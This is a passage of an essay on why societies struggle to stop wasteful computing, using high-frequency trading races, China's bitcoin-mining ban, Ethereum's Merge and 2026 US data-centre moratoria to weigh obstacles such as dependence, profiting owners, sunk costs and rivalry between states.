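People can't stop a drain they don't notice. In the trading races, for example, ordinary market data record the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts, so Aquilina and colleagues had to make a legal request for the exchange's messages to count the races. A known remedy is for exchanges to collect orders for a short time and process them together, so that tiny differences in speed stop mattering. The researchers estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. But regulators in several countries had investigated fast trading without agreeing on what to do.

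Data centres are much easier to see, and Americans have begun to restrict them. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted almost 400 new bills about data centres in 12 months. Only 11% of the latest bills offered developers new or larger incentives, compared with 32% of those Bernard reviewed in summer 2025. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Most of these measures are temporary, to give officials time to write rules. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that some governments now adopt restrictions before anyone proposes a project.

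On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on new hyperscale data centres. It halts state environmental permits for up to a year, according to the governor's announcement in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers Launched by Governor*. It applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). At the time, large projects in the state, including data centres, were seeking grid connections for more than 12 gigawatts. Running constantly, they would use 105 TWh a year, about two-thirds of what the world's AI-focused data centres used in 2025, though developers often ask for more power than they end up using. In December, a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s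 Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026).

These restrictions came when AI's electricity use would still have had to double more than six times to reach half of the world's total. Their supporters didn't have to prove that the computing was useless, because they objected to its effects on bills, water and their surroundings, which are the same whether a data centre designs medicines or runs forgotten agents. People would probably notice electricity use on a catastrophic scale even if they couldn't tell that it was wasted.

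### Dependence on the same systems

People may notice a drain but not stop it because they depend on the same systems for something else. If an AI company's data centre hosts a hospital's records and also runs a million pointless sales agents, a government can't close it without harming patients.

New York's order is consistent with this worry, since it leaves every existing data centre running, and Hochul is promoting AI use in state offices. But the order is weak evidence, because refusing a permit is easier than closing a business, even one that nobody depends on.

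People ended most of the cryptocurrency Ethereum's electricity use while keeping its payment service. Ethereum used to rely on mining, as bitcoin does. In 2022, in a change known as the Merge, it switched to a system in which participants deposit some of their currency for the chance to add transactions. Energy use fell by 99.98%, according to a Cambridge report that Mathew (2026) describes in *Ethereum News*. In Gans and Gandal's model, the two systems cost participants the same amount overall. But the cost of deposits is mostly the income participants could have earned by using the money elsewhere, so they can keep competing without taking much electricity from anyone else.

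A government could try to do the same with AI by shutting down the sales agents and leaving the hospital's records alone. That would be much harder if a single agent handled both a company's useful work and its worthless competition.

### Owners who profit

Some people gain from a drain and will try to keep it going. After China banned Bitcoin mining, the country's reported share of the world total fell to zero for two months, then jumped to about 22% in September 2021. Nobody could have built that many new sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had carried on in secret and disguised their locations until they felt safer. The machines did nothing to avoid being switched off, but their owners hid them because they were making money.

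A single project can have a large influence on state policy. In April 2026, Maine's legislators approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after they declined to exempt a proposed development in the town of Jay. Collins (2026), in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*, found in June that state restrictions were struggling to pass while towns and local councils were having more success. Aton suggests this is partly because companies find it harder to lobby hundreds of local governments.

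The clearest case of owners losing is New York, where a statewide moratorium halted $10 billion of data centre development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Data Center Watch reports that candidates in several states have blamed election defeats on their support for data centres. They may be wrong about why they lost, but politicians who believe them will be more cautious. These cases support the view that ordinary politics can restrain a drain while most people still have votes and the owners are a small minority.

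### Machines already paid for

An owner who has bought a machine will run it as long as it earns more than its running costs. Suppose a machine costs $10,000, lasts five years, and each year earns $3,000 and uses $2,000 of electricity. It will earn back only half its price, but switching it off would lose the owner another $1,000 a year. The Chinese miners had a similar reason to ship their machines abroad. By the end of August 2021, about two months after the ban, the world's mining power had recovered by 20%, which Rauchs takes as a sign that some of the machines were running again overseas.

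Ethereum stopped paying for mining even though its miners had also paid for their machines, some of which they could use to mine other currencies. China's ban, by contrast, had left the reward for mining in place. Ethereum could remove it because its users and developers adopted one new set of rules for everyone, so no miner had to give up alone while the others continued.

Existing machines also wear out. They can prolong a drain for several years, or longer if their owners have signed long contracts, but they don't give anyone a reason to buy replacements.

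### Rivalry between states

A country that stops a contest on its own may just move it to other countries, as happened when the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia gained most of the mining that China lost. The Cambridge researchers suggest that cheap power and favourable laws attracted miners to some American states. If the contest had been for military power, China would have had an even stronger reason not to stop first.

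Yet Kazakhstan's government acted once the power shortage became severe, even though it stood to lose some of its gains to rivals. After repeated power cuts in late 2021, it raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on those who hadn't registered. The country's mining power fell by about 9% between October and January, although the power cuts and a week without internet account for some of that.

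The decline in incentives suggests that American states have also become less eager to compete for data centres. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, report that supporters of AI fear New York's pause will encourage Democrats in other states to add their own restrictions.

All of these rivalries are commercial. The closest military precedent is the nuclear arms race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to reduce their arsenals and could check compliance partly by counting missiles and launchers. Checking that a rival was not using its data centres for weapons would be much harder, because the same computers can design both drones and medicines.

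### Obstacles without resisting machines

Each of these obstacles can hinder efforts to stop a drain even if all the machines stop on command. In the cases above, the resistance came from people, who hid machines, shipped them abroad or vetoed laws. The argument that damage from a passive system is easy to contain is therefore incomplete, because the system's owners may resist.

Three of the obstacles weaken as a drain grows. A larger drain is easier to see, old machines wear out, and the owners who profit face more and more people who lose from it. These obstacles can probably protect ordinary waste for years, but they are unlikely to last through six or seven doublings without help. Bitcoin and the trading races have lasted a long time partly because they are small. Bitcoin uses roughly 0.6% of the world's electricity, and most investors would never notice losing 50 pence.

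Dependence on AI and rivalry between states can get stronger instead. A shutdown becomes more disruptive as AI does more work, and stopping first becomes more dangerous as a rival gains computing power. The evidence for rivalry is stronger, since cryptocurrency mining moved elsewhere when China banned it. The case for dependence is mostly theoretical, because no government has yet tried to switch off AI systems that its hospitals, banks and offices could not do without.
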